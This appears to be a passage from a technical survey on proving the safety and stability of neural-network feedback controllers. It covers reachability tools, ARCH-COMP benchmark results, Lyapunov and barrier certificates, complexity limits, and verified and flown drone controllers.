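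The shape of the enclosure can also cause growth. For example, suppose a plant with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees every period and changes nothing else. If the program stores each set as a square with sides parallel to the axes, it has to enclose the tilted square in a new one each period, and the sides become √2 times as long. After eight periods the true set is back where it started, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*.

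### Keeping the state and the command linked

Tracking the state as a formula instead of a range solves the first problem. If the starting state is x = ε, where ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1, the command is also ε, and the next state is 1.2ε − ε = 0.2ε. After five periods the formula is 0.00032ε, which is exact.

A *zonotope* extends this to several variables. It is a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. A linear plant only rotates and stretches those vectors, so there is no wrapping. Using the same unknowns for the state and the command also preserves the link between them.

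A ReLU that may be either on or off is not linear, so the program replaces it with a straight line and adds a new unknown for the error. For the two-ReLU network of the running example, with a start between −2 and 2, the standard zonotope formulas give 0.25x, plus or minus 0.375. The next state is therefore 0.95x, plus or minus 0.375, which can be as large as 2.275, although the true maximum is 1.9. The upper bound rises to 2.69 after a second period, and the enclosure keeps growing even though every true trajectory from this set shrinks.

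Everett and colleagues (2021) used linear bounds that tie the command to the measurement in this way. When they also split the starting set, their method was five times less conservative than the previous best and took 150 times less computation. This link is easy to preserve within each period when the plant model advances in discrete periods. Li and colleagues treat the plant and the network as a single computation and bound the next state directly. But if the program then stores only a box, it still loses the links between state variables.

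Kochdumper and colleagues get a closer fit with curved sets called *polynomial zonotopes*, in which the unknowns may be multiplied together or raised to powers. For a ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and 1, a straight line needs an error band 0.5 wide, while the curve (z + 1)²/4 needs one only 0.25 wide. The state and the command also share their unknowns, which they give as a main reason their results are tight. They found that JuliaReach, a competing tool, loses some of these links between state and command when it encloses Taylor models in ordinary zonotopes, and that error intervals grow rapidly in tools that use Taylor models throughout.

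Some of that growth occurs because a Taylor polynomial matches a function at one point, while an enclosure has to be accurate over a whole set. For the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that many controllers use instead of the ReLU, the Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs between −π and π. Outside that range, adding terms makes the approximation worse. Xie and Alanwar replaced Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole interval, and proved that these have no such limit. In their simplest example, the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the true range, and a Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree is 1.3 times as wide. The change makes no difference for plants whose equations are already polynomials, and it helps little when the sets are narrow.

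More elaborate sets take more computation, and the number of terms in a full polynomial rises steeply with the number of state variables. Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, instead restricts the polynomials to linear and nearly linear ones of fixed size, so that a graphics processor can handle many sets in parallel. They tested it on systems with up to 72 dimensions and used it inside a planner that recomputes its enclosures while the robot is moving.

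### Splitting the starting set

As with a network alone, a program can tighten its approximations by cutting the starting set into pieces and following each piece through the loop. In the two-ReLU example, one cut at zero is again enough. It lowers the upper bound after one period from 2.275 to exactly 1.9, and the enclosures now shrink toward zero, as they should.

Each piece takes more computation than it would for a network alone, because the tool has to follow it through the entire run. Cutting each of six ranges into eight makes 262,144 pieces. Choosing which ranges to cut, and how finely, was still an open problem in 2023, and most of the tools below rely on cuts chosen by hand for each benchmark.

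### What the tools could verify in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, has a category for loops with neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools applied to 12 benchmarks on the same hardware:

- CORA uses the polynomial zonotopes described above.
- CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant.
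- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- immrax uses intervals and polytopes. It assumes that the network updates its command continuously, without sample-and-hold, which can change the verdict.

A year earlier, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools on the same benchmarks. The tools that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same instances, though JuliaReach became considerably faster on several.

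| Benchmark | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | Proved, 5 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 7 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Airplane | 12 | Violation, 7 s | Violation, 6 s | Violation, 2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Proved from a smaller start set, 227 s | Unknown | No result |
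| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a system is to verify. Three tools solved the 12-variable airplane problem in seconds because the controller violates the specification, and one violating trajectory is enough to prove that. CORA first looks for such a trajectory by simulation, then recomputes it with sets to account for the simulation's numerical errors.

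The quadrotor benchmark is the closest to a real drone. Its 12 state variables are three positions, three velocities, three angles and three rotation rates. The controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and updates its command every 0.1 seconds. At the start, each position and velocity can be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while the angles and rotation rates are exactly zero. The controller has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and hold it there. The time horizon is 5 seconds, which is 50 commands.

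All three tools compute valid enclosures, but only CORA and CROWN-Reach proved this for the full starting ranges. CORA took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took nearly an hour because it split each of the three position ranges into eight and one velocity range into two, then verified all 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach returned "unknown", although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. It could prove the property only after its developers shrank the starting ranges to ±0.004, which is 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions and covers a trillionth of the original volume.

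Commands are more frequent in the cart-pole, a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, whose controller acts every 0.02 seconds. The specification runs to 10 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 commands. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because of this number, since the enclosure can grow with each command. CORA succeeded only after its developers cut each starting range to 40% of its original width. The quadrotor benchmark's controller issues only ten commands a second, while some real drone controllers issue 500 or more.

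### Why docking remains unsolved

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and must slow down as it gets closer. The plant is linear with only four states, and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. For 40 seconds, the speed in metres per second may never exceed

0.2 + 0.002054 × distance in metres

CORA and JuliaReach both failed to prove this property, though their simulations show no violation. Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, which is the only nonlinear specification in the competition. Both sides of its inequality contain the square root of a sum of squares, so a tool has to relate two velocities to two positions.

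The starting set also leaves almost no margin. Each position coordinate starts between 70 and 106 metres, and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. At the worst corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moving at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403, so an enclosure that overstates the speed by 2% breaks the rule. JuliaReach proved the same nonlinear rule in 7 seconds once its developers halved the starting speeds, so the form of the rule cannot be the only obstacle. CORA has a separate problem. Its enclosure of the positions grows out of control during the 40 seconds, while the simulated trajectories stay close together.

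### Splitting in the middle of a run

The usual methods split only the starting set. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends branch and bound, which works well for networks alone, to the entire loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, chains all the control periods into a single large computation. It bounds the plant's nonlinear terms above and below with linear functions, as a network verifier does for a ReLU, so that the same bound propagation can run through both plant and network.

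CLIPPER first computes a box for each period, which is fast but loses the links between periods. Where the boxes are too loose to settle the question, it computes linear bounds that reach back over many periods to the starting state. If these are still too loose, it splits the problem, either by separating a neuron's on and off cases or by dividing the range of a state variable at any period. It chooses a split by estimating how much each option would improve the final bound.

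With 96 pieces in both cases, adding cuts in the middle gave a final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only at the start. CLIPPER never split a neuron on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, because most of the looseness came from the plant. In one benchmark, a simple car, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons could be either on or off over the states in question. For small controllers like these, better network verification alone would therefore gain little.

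Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition, after converting the plants to discrete time. It solved ten, compared with eight for CORA and seven for immrax. Four of the instances had false specifications, and a tool counted as solving those if it computed the reachable sets. Of the eight true specifications, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. CLIPPER was often much faster (half a second against 60 on adaptive cruise control), but CORA was faster on the car and on two robot navigation tasks, where turning makes CLIPPER's boxes looser through the wrapping effect.

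No tool in that comparison solved the quadrotor or the docking problem. This does not contradict CORA's 33-second quadrotor proof, because the discrete version is a different system that replaces the differential equation with one straight-line step every 0.1 seconds.

CLIPPER can also at least partly handle controllers that work from images. Earlier work on a simulated emergency braking system divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells but could not determine whether 3,868 of them were safe. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe, partly with a stopping-distance calculation that needs no analysis of the network, and left 2,752 undecided.

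### Working backward from the goal

A program can also shorten the forward calculation by computing the last few periods backward from the goal or the unsafe region. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a forward calculation that covers most of the run. In the example with f(x) = x, suppose the goal is to bring x between −0.1 and 0.1. Any x between −0.5 and 0.5 gets there in one period, so the forward enclosure only has to fit inside that wider range one period earlier.

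The two kinds of property need opposite approximations of the backward set. To prove that the loop avoids an unsafe region, the backward set must contain every state that might lead there, and the forward set must not overlap it. Extra states in the backward set do not invalidate this proof. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, the backward set may contain only states that are certain to lead there, and the forward set must lie inside it. Extra states would make this proof invalid.

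Computing backward is harder because many inputs can give a network the same output, so the program cannot run the network in reverse. FABRIC searches for the smallest and largest values of each state variable from which the next state could be in the target. It starts with the whole operating range, then repeats the search inside the box it found, which tightens the approximations. When the target is a goal, FABRIC proposes a box of states inside the one it found and accepts it only if a forward calculation confirms that all of them reach the goal.

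FABRIC's benefit depends on how hard the forward problem is. On the simple car, with the largest of three controllers, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to prove both that the car reaches its goal and that it avoids the unsafe states. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove the first and 409 to prove the second, a total of 794, which makes it 3.7 times as fast. With the two smaller controllers, it was about 2.2 times as fast. On an easier benchmark, in which an actuator steadies a moving cart, forward analysis took 2 to 3 seconds and FABRIC was several times slower. On attitude control, FABRIC was faster for the avoidance property but took up to twice as long to prove both.

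### What a finite-time proof leaves unsaid

A finite-time proof doesn't cover what happens after its last period. Suppose x in the running example starts between −0.1 and 0.1 and the controller does nothing, so x grows by 20% each period. After 12 periods, x is still between −0.9 and 0.9. A verifier would prove that x stays between −1 and 1 for 12 periods, but x could leave that range in the thirteenth.

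A proof for a fixed time extends to all later times if the enclosure at some later time lies inside the starting set, because the same argument can then be repeated indefinitely. With f(x) = x, this happens after one period. It does not happen for the quadrotor, which starts at altitudes between −0.4 and 0.4 metres and finishes near 1 metre. The quadrotor proof also covers only drones that start perfectly level and without rotation. Its requirement concerns only altitude, so a drone that drifted sideways the whole time would still meet it.

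A proof about a discrete-time model also doesn't cover the states between samples. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers half a metre in 0.1 seconds and could clip a thin obstacle without being inside it at any sampled moment. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to the discrete map. Extending them to the continuous plant requires a bound on the error of each time step and an enclosure of the states between samples. CORA and other continuous-time tools compute that enclosure as part of step 4. A proof covers gusts and sensor errors only if the engineer has put them into the model with definite limits, and the ARCH-COMP quadrotor model contains neither.

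## Proving that the loop returns to its operating point

To get a proof that holds for all time, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a number computed from the state that falls every time the loop runs. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in 1892.

### A number that falls every period

Write x* for the operating point and g(x) for the state one period after x. In their tutorial on alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues state the conditions for a loop that advances in discrete periods. They concern a continuous function V and a set S of states around x*:

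- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in S.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number above zero.
- If x is in S, then g(x) is in S too. Engineers call such a set *forward invariant*.

If all three conditions hold, the loop returns to x* from every state in S. Each condition concerns a single period, but the next state is also in S, so the same conditions apply in every later period. After t periods, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. It therefore shrinks toward zero, and V is zero only at x*. The verifier examines only one period, however long the machine will run, so the enclosures do not grow from one period to the next.

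In the running example, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − f(x(t)), the simplest candidate is V = x². Suppose f(0) = 0 and the slope of f lies between 0.5 and 1.5 everywhere. Each period then multiplies x by a factor between −0.3 and 0.7. The square of that factor is at most 0.49, so V falls to at most 49% of its previous value each period, and κ = 0.51. After ten periods, V is less than a thousandth of its initial value.

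With several state variables, the distance from the operating point usually doesn't work as V. A drone that has drifted sideways has to tilt to get back, so its tilt grows while its position error shrinks. A suitable V weighs these variables against each other, much as energy combines height and speed, and finding one is usually the hard part of the proof.

The loop must also have an equilibrium at x*. Training rarely achieves this exactly, and even a small constant error in the command moves the equilibrium, so no proof of return to x* can succeed. The usual remedy is to subtract the network's output at x* from its output at every state, then add the command that holds the plant at x*.

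### The region of attraction

The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the loop returns to its operating point. The actuator often limits this region, however good the controller is. If commands in the example cannot exceed 1 in size, the strongest correction takes x to 1.2x − 1, which is less than x only when x is below 5. Even with the strongest correction, a state that starts at 5 stays there, and one that starts at 5.1 goes to 5.12, then 5.144, and diverges.

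Detailleur and colleagues analyze a two-variable plant with the same limitation. One variable grows by 5% per period and the command can change it by at most 0.1, so no controller can bring it back from beyond 2. Since such a plant can't be stable from every starting state, the engineer has to prove stability for a limited region of starting states instead.

A Lyapunov proof certifies a subset of the true region, and the size of that subset depends on how fast a return the engineer requires. For the two-ReLU network, whose true region runs from −2.5 to 2.5, the conditions with V = x² and κ = 0.01 hold up to about 2.44. With κ = 0.1, which requires a faster return, they hold only up to 1.99.

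A network verifier works on boxes, but the natural choice for S is a *sublevel set*, meaning all states where V is below some number ρ. Older methods proved that V falls throughout a box and then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out that this requirement is too strict, because V must fall even in corners of the box from which the loop may never return, and that the resulting set is too small, because it leaves out any part of the region that touches the box's edge.

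Yang and colleagues instead ask the verifier to prove that, for every x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. For the two-ReLU network on the box from −3 to 3, the old condition is false because V rises when x is beyond 2.5. The new condition holds with ρ = 5.76 and κ = 0.01, and it certifies every start between −2.4 and 2.4. In their two-variable example, the old method certifies a disc, and the new one certifies the square around it, which has 27% more area.

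### Quadratic constraints and semidefinite programming

A network verifier checks a V that somebody supplies. Semidefinite programming, the optimization method behind LipSDP, can search for V as well, provided that the engineer describes the controller by polynomial inequalities. If the slope of f lies between 0.5 and 1.5, for example, then (f − 0.5x)(1.5x − f) is never negative. The following identity holds for any numbers x and f:

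0.49x² − (1.2x − f)² = 1.4(f − 0.5x)(1.5x − f) + 0.4(f − 0.5x)²

The left side is 0.49 times the current V, minus the next V. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the next V is at most 49% of the current V. This is the earlier result in a form that a computer can find by itself. Here the computer only had to find the multipliers 1.4 and 0.4, but in general it searches for the coefficients of V at the same time.

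The proof covers every controller that satisfies the inequality, which makes the result robust. But the method can fail on a stable loop because another controller that satisfies the inequality would make the loop unstable. In *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, Korda (2021) removes this source of failure by describing each ReLU exactly. For a ReLU with input z and output y, the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 all hold only if y = max(0, z). V may also depend on the outputs of the network's hidden layers, so its formula can differ between regions of the state space. Korda's examples have up to 50 state variables, several hundred neurons and 30 layers.

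This method requires the plant's equations to be polynomial, so an engineer must first rewrite a drone model that contains sines and cosines. Smooth activations such as tanh don't satisfy polynomial equations, so Detailleur and colleagues designed substitutes for two of them that do. If the search fails, the loop may or may not return to its operating point. The engineer can try again with higher-degree polynomials, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the degree.

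Detailleur and colleagues applied the method to a small ReLU network, with two layers of five neurons, that imitates a model predictive controller for the plant described above. The certified region has a smaller volume than the set of states for which the original controller has a solution, but it includes some states outside that set. From those states too, the network provably returns the plant to its operating point.

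### Learned Lyapunov functions

A neural network can serve as V, and Yang and colleagues trained one together with a controller. Their V is |φ(x) − φ(x*)|, where φ is a network, plus a term that grows with the distance from x*. This formula is zero at x* and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights are, so they only had to prove that V decreases. A gradient search finds states where V does not decrease enough, and training adjusts the controller and V to correct these failures. Alpha-beta-CROWN then checks the decrease condition over the whole box.

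They applied this to simulations of a pendulum, a path-tracking vehicle and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024) calls these simulations "modest", though more complex than earlier work in the field.

The method needed a good initial controller and a well-chosen box. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reduced both requirements by using a theorem by the mathematician Zubov. The theorem describes a Lyapunov function W that lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. One way to build W is to add up the deviation from the operating point over the whole future trajectory and map the total into that range. In the two-ReLU example, the sum of |x| over all periods is 3.3 when x starts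 at 1 and 33 when it starts at 2.4. The sum is infinite when x starts at 2.5, because x stays there.

An approximate W therefore shows where the boundary lies, even early in training. This matters because the region can be much smaller than the training box. For a cart-pole, it filled less than 1% of the final box, so nearly all random samples would have been states from which the loop doesn't return. The first stage of training samples from both sides of the estimated boundary. It also simulates trajectories and enlarges the box to contain every one that returns. The second stage searches for counterexamples and repairs them.

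| System | States | Region size, Yang and colleagues | Region size, two-stage method | Evidence for the two-stage region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 71 | 2,947 | Proof, 3.6 seconds |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 217 | 1,169 | Proof, 3.9 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | No result | 306 | Proof, 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 2.3 | 6.6 million | A search found no counterexample |
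| Full quadrotor | 12 | No result | 1.2 billion | Over a million sampled runs all returned |

The sizes are volumes in the units of the state variables, averaged over training runs, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Those comparisons are approximate because the earlier method used discrete-time models and the two-stage method used continuous-time ones. The gain on the pendulums is still large, and it is proved. The apparent gain on the planar quadrotor is very large, but the evidence for it is a search that found no counterexamples. For that drone, the verifier proved only that trajectories starting in one particular set never leave it, which took 58 hours.

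The check is harder in continuous time because the verifier has to bound the rate of change of V. This rate is the gradient of V multiplied by the plant's velocity, and linear bounds handle products of two varying quantities poorly. Alpha-beta-CROWN still needed only 3 to 4 seconds for each of the two-variable systems, while dReal, the general-purpose solver that earlier work relied on, took between two minutes and 11 hours.

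One of the experiments also shows that a controller can do well in tests without having a valid certificate. When Li and colleagues stopped after the first stage of the two-stage method, every sampled trajectory of the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor returned in all training runs, but none of the controllers passed even the search for counterexamples. A counterexample here is a state where V fails to decrease, which invalidates the certificate but doesn't show that the loop is unstable. On the full quadrotor, longer searches still found such states after both stages.

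### The neighbourhood of the operating point

Near x*, both V and its decrease approach zero, so even a small error in the bounds exceeds the margin. For example, if f(x) = 0.7x, then V = x² becomes 0.49x² after one period. On a piece from 0 to h, interval bounds place the new V between 0 and 0.49h² and the old V between 0 and h². These bounds imply that V could rise by 0.49h², so the answer is "unknown". Splitting the piece doesn't help, because one half still touches zero and has the same problem.

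Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of x*, and the guarantee depends on how they do so. The two-stage method leaves out a sublevel set, V ≤ c₁. It proves that V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and a larger number c₂, and that no trajectory escapes through the sides of the box. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then enters the small set in finite time and stays there, though it might circle x* without converging. An engineer can sometimes prove convergence by hand. The two-ReLU network is exactly 0.5x between −1 and 1, so near zero the loop is linear, and the state converges to zero because the loop's factor of 0.7 is below 1.

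A real machine never settles exactly anyway, because something is always pushing it. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a version of the conditions for disturbances of limited size. V no longer has to fall every period, but may rise by an amount that depends on the disturbance w. If a push of up to 0.1 is added to the example each period, then x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + w, and

(0.7x + w)² ≤ 0.7x² + w²/0.3

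The last term is at most 0.033, so the 30% decrease outweighs it whenever V exceeds 0.11. A state that starts within 0.34 of zero therefore stays within that distance, whatever the sequence of pushes.

### Enumerating the linear regions

When V is a ReLU network, its linear pieces divide the state space into finitely many regions. For example, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has one region on each side of zero. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lists all the regions and checks each one separately. The tool enumerates the regions of V's network, while the controller is part of the plant equations and may use smooth activations.

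V is linear on each flat-sided region, so its minimum there is at a corner, and evaluating V at the corners is enough to prove that it is positive. The gradient of V is constant within a region, so to show that V falls, Hyperlyve has to bound only the plant's equations, weighted by fixed numbers. This avoids products of varying quantities, which other verifiers have difficulty bounding. Hyperlyve finds the regions by starting in one and crossing each of its faces into the next. The work splits well across processors, and for one network with eight inputs, Hyperlyve listed 6.4 million regions in under 16 minutes.

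Yarbrough and colleagues combined this with training and compared it with three other tools, including the two-stage method's verifier, limiting each run to one hour.

| System | States | Neural controller | Hyperlyve | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Yes | 11 s | 318 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | Yes | 3,194 s | No certificate |
| Lorenz system | 3 | No | 43 s | 251 s |
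| Epidemic model, 3 groups | 3 | No | 7 s | 2.6 s |
| Epidemic model, 10 groups | 10 | No | 77 s | No certificate |

The ten-dimensional result involves no controller, and its V needed only about a hundred regions. Among loops with a neural controller, the largest system has four state variables, the same as the cart-pole. For the robot arm, finding V took most of the time. Checking the finished V took 143 seconds, while alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two tools in the 2026 verification competition, both timed out on it. Hyperlyve also leaves out a much smaller neighbourhood, with a radius of one millionth, compared with a ten-thousandth or more for the others. It verifies existing controllers but cannot yet design them.

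Yarbrough and colleagues describe the entire box as certified, but their tests do not check that trajectories stay in it. One of their systems is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂

on the box from −10 to 10. At the corner (10, 10), x₁ rises at a rate of 90 and leaves the box at once. This particular system returns from everywhere, as other mathematicians had already proved. In general, though, a V that falls throughout a box guarantees return only from the sublevel sets that fit inside it, and comparisons of certified volume should use those.

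### When the controller cannot see the whole state

All of these proofs are harder when sensors measure only part of the state, a situation called *output feedback*. The controller then needs an *observer*, a program that estimates the full state by running a model of the plant alongside the real one and correcting the estimate with each measurement. The estimate can be wrong, so the proof must also cover its error e.

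Suppose the example's controller applies half of an estimate x + e, and the observer halves the error e each period. Then x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) − 0.5e(t). Starting from x = 0 and e = 1, the controller pushes x to −0.5, so V = x² rises from zero and can no longer be used to prove that the loop returns to its operating point. The function x² + e² can be used instead, because it falls from 1 to 0.5 in that period and also falls from every other nonzero start.

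The number of variables has doubled, from one to two here and from two to four for a pendulum. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) notes that the observer also adds a second network to the condition. For a linear plant, engineers can design the observer and the controller separately and then combine them. This method does not work for nonlinear plants in general, so the verifier has to handle both networks, the sensor model, the plant and V in a single formula.

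Yang and colleagues were the first to certify neural controllers and observers together for general nonlinear plants. They tested the method on a pendulum with only its angle measured and on a simulated planar quadrotor that measures distances by lidar. Their model allowed uncertainty only in the starting state and the observer's first estimate of it. It left out sensor noise and wind, the usual reasons for worrying about an observer.

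Output feedback is itself part of the difficulty. In *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem of stabilizing a linear plant from its outputs with a linear controller. Standard methods solve the corresponding problem quickly when the controller sees the full state. The result settled one of the best-known open problems in control theory. ChatGPT 5.6 produced a proof, which the four mathematicians then worked with it to simplify.

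### Keeping out of a forbidden set

A stable loop can still pass through a forbidden region on its way back to its operating point, so engineers use a *barrier function* to rule that out. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which the function's value is above some threshold at every forbidden state, and the loop can never move from a state where the value is below the threshold to one where it is above. Any run that starts below the threshold therefore never enters a forbidden state.

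A barrier function need not decrease over time. If the example's controller is f(x) = 0.2x, then x(t+1) = x(t), and the state stays wherever it starts. Using |x| as the barrier function and 1.5 as the threshold, we can prove that a state starting between −1 and 1 never reaches 1.5. This loop has no Lyapunov function, because x never returns to zero from any other starting value.

For continuous time, the tutorial by Li and colleagues uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and requires dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive α. This inequality limits how fast the state can approach the boundary. The limit tightens as h shrinks, and at the boundary the state cannot move outward. A verifier can check the inequality over a box the same way it checks a Lyapunov condition.

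The sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function V can also act as barriers. If the loop starts where V is below ρ and every forbidden state has V of at least ρ, the same function proves that the loop returns to its operating point and never enters a forbidden state. When a forbidden region cuts across those sets, engineers can look for a combined function whose level sets bend around it.

Mandal and colleagues tried this on the spacecraft docking task that CORA and JuliaReach could not settle. They first made the problem easier by starting training within 5 metres of the target instead of 150 and using 20 neurons in each of the network's two hidden layers instead of 256. The reachability methods they tried still failed, but training with a combined Lyapunov and barrier certificate produced a controller with a proof of safe behavior. Certificates can evidently succeed where enclosures grow too fast,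 but Mandal and colleagues could train the controller to suit the proof, while CORA and JuliaReach had to verify one that was already trained.

### What is provably hard

No method can decide stability quickly in every case. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997) proved in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems* that basic stability questions are NP-hard or undecidable for very simple nonlinear systems, including some that follow one linear rule in half of the state space and another in the other half. Detailleur and colleagues conclude from this that deciding asymptotic stability with a neural controller is NP-hard in general, even when the network has a single neuron.

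Korda proved that once larger networks are allowed, no algorithm can decide, for every linear plant with a ReLU controller, whether the loop returns from every starting state. The proof uses twice the example's two-ReLU network, a function that equals x between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. The question was already known to be undecidable for linear systems with such limits, and ReLU controllers can reproduce all of those systems. So no formula can determine in advance how large a semidefinite program an engineer should try before giving up.

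These results concern algorithms that must answer correctly for every possible loop. They don't rule out a proof for a particular loop, as the running example shows. Because the network has only one neuron, the difficulty must come from the plant, which can have any number of state variables. A loop whose controller has few neurons can therefore still be hard to prove stable.

The undecidability also depends on asking about all starting states, however far away. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, a 2014 paper, shows that stability questions generally become decidable on a bounded region if the answer may include a small numerical tolerance. Real machines operate within bounded regions. Checking a proposed V is also a more limited task than deciding stability. Yarbrough and colleagues classify the check for ReLU functions as co-NP-complete, though it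 may still take exponential time in the worst case. Engineers can usually choose the controller, so if the verifier returns "unknown" for one network, they can train another whose stability is easier to prove.

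## Drones: what has been flown and what has been verified

The most capable neural drone controllers have flown without proofs, and most proofs about such controllers concern simulated drones. A landing controller from 2018 comes closest to having both a proof and real flights, but its network only predicts a force, and a conventional controller issues the commands.

### Neural Lander: a flight with a stability argument

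A drone's rotors produce extra lift close to the ground. This *ground effect* can hold the drone just above the surface when it should be touching down. The standard formulas for this effect assume steady airflow, which a landing drone doesn't have. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) trained a ReLU network to predict the extra force instead.

To collect training data, a pilot flew the 1.47-kilogram drone by hand for 350 seconds, much of it between 5 centimetres and 1.5 metres above the ground. The network learned to predict what remained of the measured acceleration after the effects of gravity and expected thrust were subtracted. Its inputs are height, velocity, attitude and the motor commands. In flight, a conventional tracking controller calculates the total force needed and subtracts the network's prediction.

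The running example shows why this helps. Suppose an unknown force d also acts on the plant:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + d − u(t)

If the network predicts d̂ and the controller applies u = 0.5x + d̂, then x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t) + (d − d̂). With a prediction error of at most 0.03, x settles within 0.03/0.3 = 0.1 of zero, however large the force is.

The force from ground effect depends on the motor speeds that the controller is choosing, so the command appears on both sides of its own equation. Shi and colleagues used the previous command in the prediction, computed a new command, and repeated. In the example, if d̂ = 0.4u and x = 1, the equation is u = 0.5 + 0.4u. Starting from zero, repeated substitution gives 0.5, 0.7, 0.78 and so on, approaching 0.83. If the prediction were 1.5u, the values would be 0.5, 1.25, 2.4 and so on, growing without bound. The network's sensitivity to the command therefore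 has to stay below a limit, and Shi and colleagues enforced one with spectral normalisation.

Their stability theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The planned trajectory has bounded position, velocity and acceleration.
- Between updates, the command changes by at most ρ times the tracking error s, which combines the errors in position and velocity.
- The network's prediction error never exceeds ε over the states and commands in use.

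The tracking error then shrinks exponentially until it is at most ε/(k − Lρ), where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and k is the smallest feedback gain, which must exceed Lρ. The proof uses half the mass times s² as a Lyapunov function and takes a few lines by hand. It requires no verifier and applies to networks of any size.

The third assumption causes most of the difficulty. Shi and colleagues support it by citing evidence that networks predict well on data similar to their training data, but they give no value for ε, so the theorem gives no figure in centimetres for the final error. They justify the second assumption by arguing that the motors and the attitude controller react much faster than the position controller, which runs about ten times a second. That argument limits the change in command to a small constant, but the theorem requires a limit that shrinks with s. With a constant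 limit, the error would still be bounded, but the bound would be larger.

The conventional controller alone left a height error of 13 centimetres on landing. Adding the network reduced that error to zero and cut sideways drift by as much as 90%. When the drone flew an ellipse that crossed the edge of a table, the network reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. Networks trained without spectral normalisation sometimes produced unexpected outputs that led to a crash. The flights took place in a room with 17 motion-capture cameras, which gave the controller an accurate position 100 times a second.

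### Racing drones

The strongest recent flights come from racing, where the network does send the commands. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone from Delft University of Technology that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It beat the other autonomous teams and then three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The drone weighs 966 grams and carries a single camera. It completed two laps of an 11-gate track in 16.56 seconds on its fastest run, and its top speed was 28 metres per second.

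One network finds the gates in the camera image, and conventional software combines its output with motion-sensor readings to estimate the drone's state. A second network, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, told Live Science that the control network trained in a physics simulator without images (*World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*).

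Most racing networks output a total thrust and three rotation rates, which a conventional inner controller converts to motor commands. *SkyDreamer* (2025) points out that direct motor control is easier to model, because a motor's response is simpler than an inner controller's behavior. Direct motor control would also make it easier to prove properties of the loop, for the same reason.

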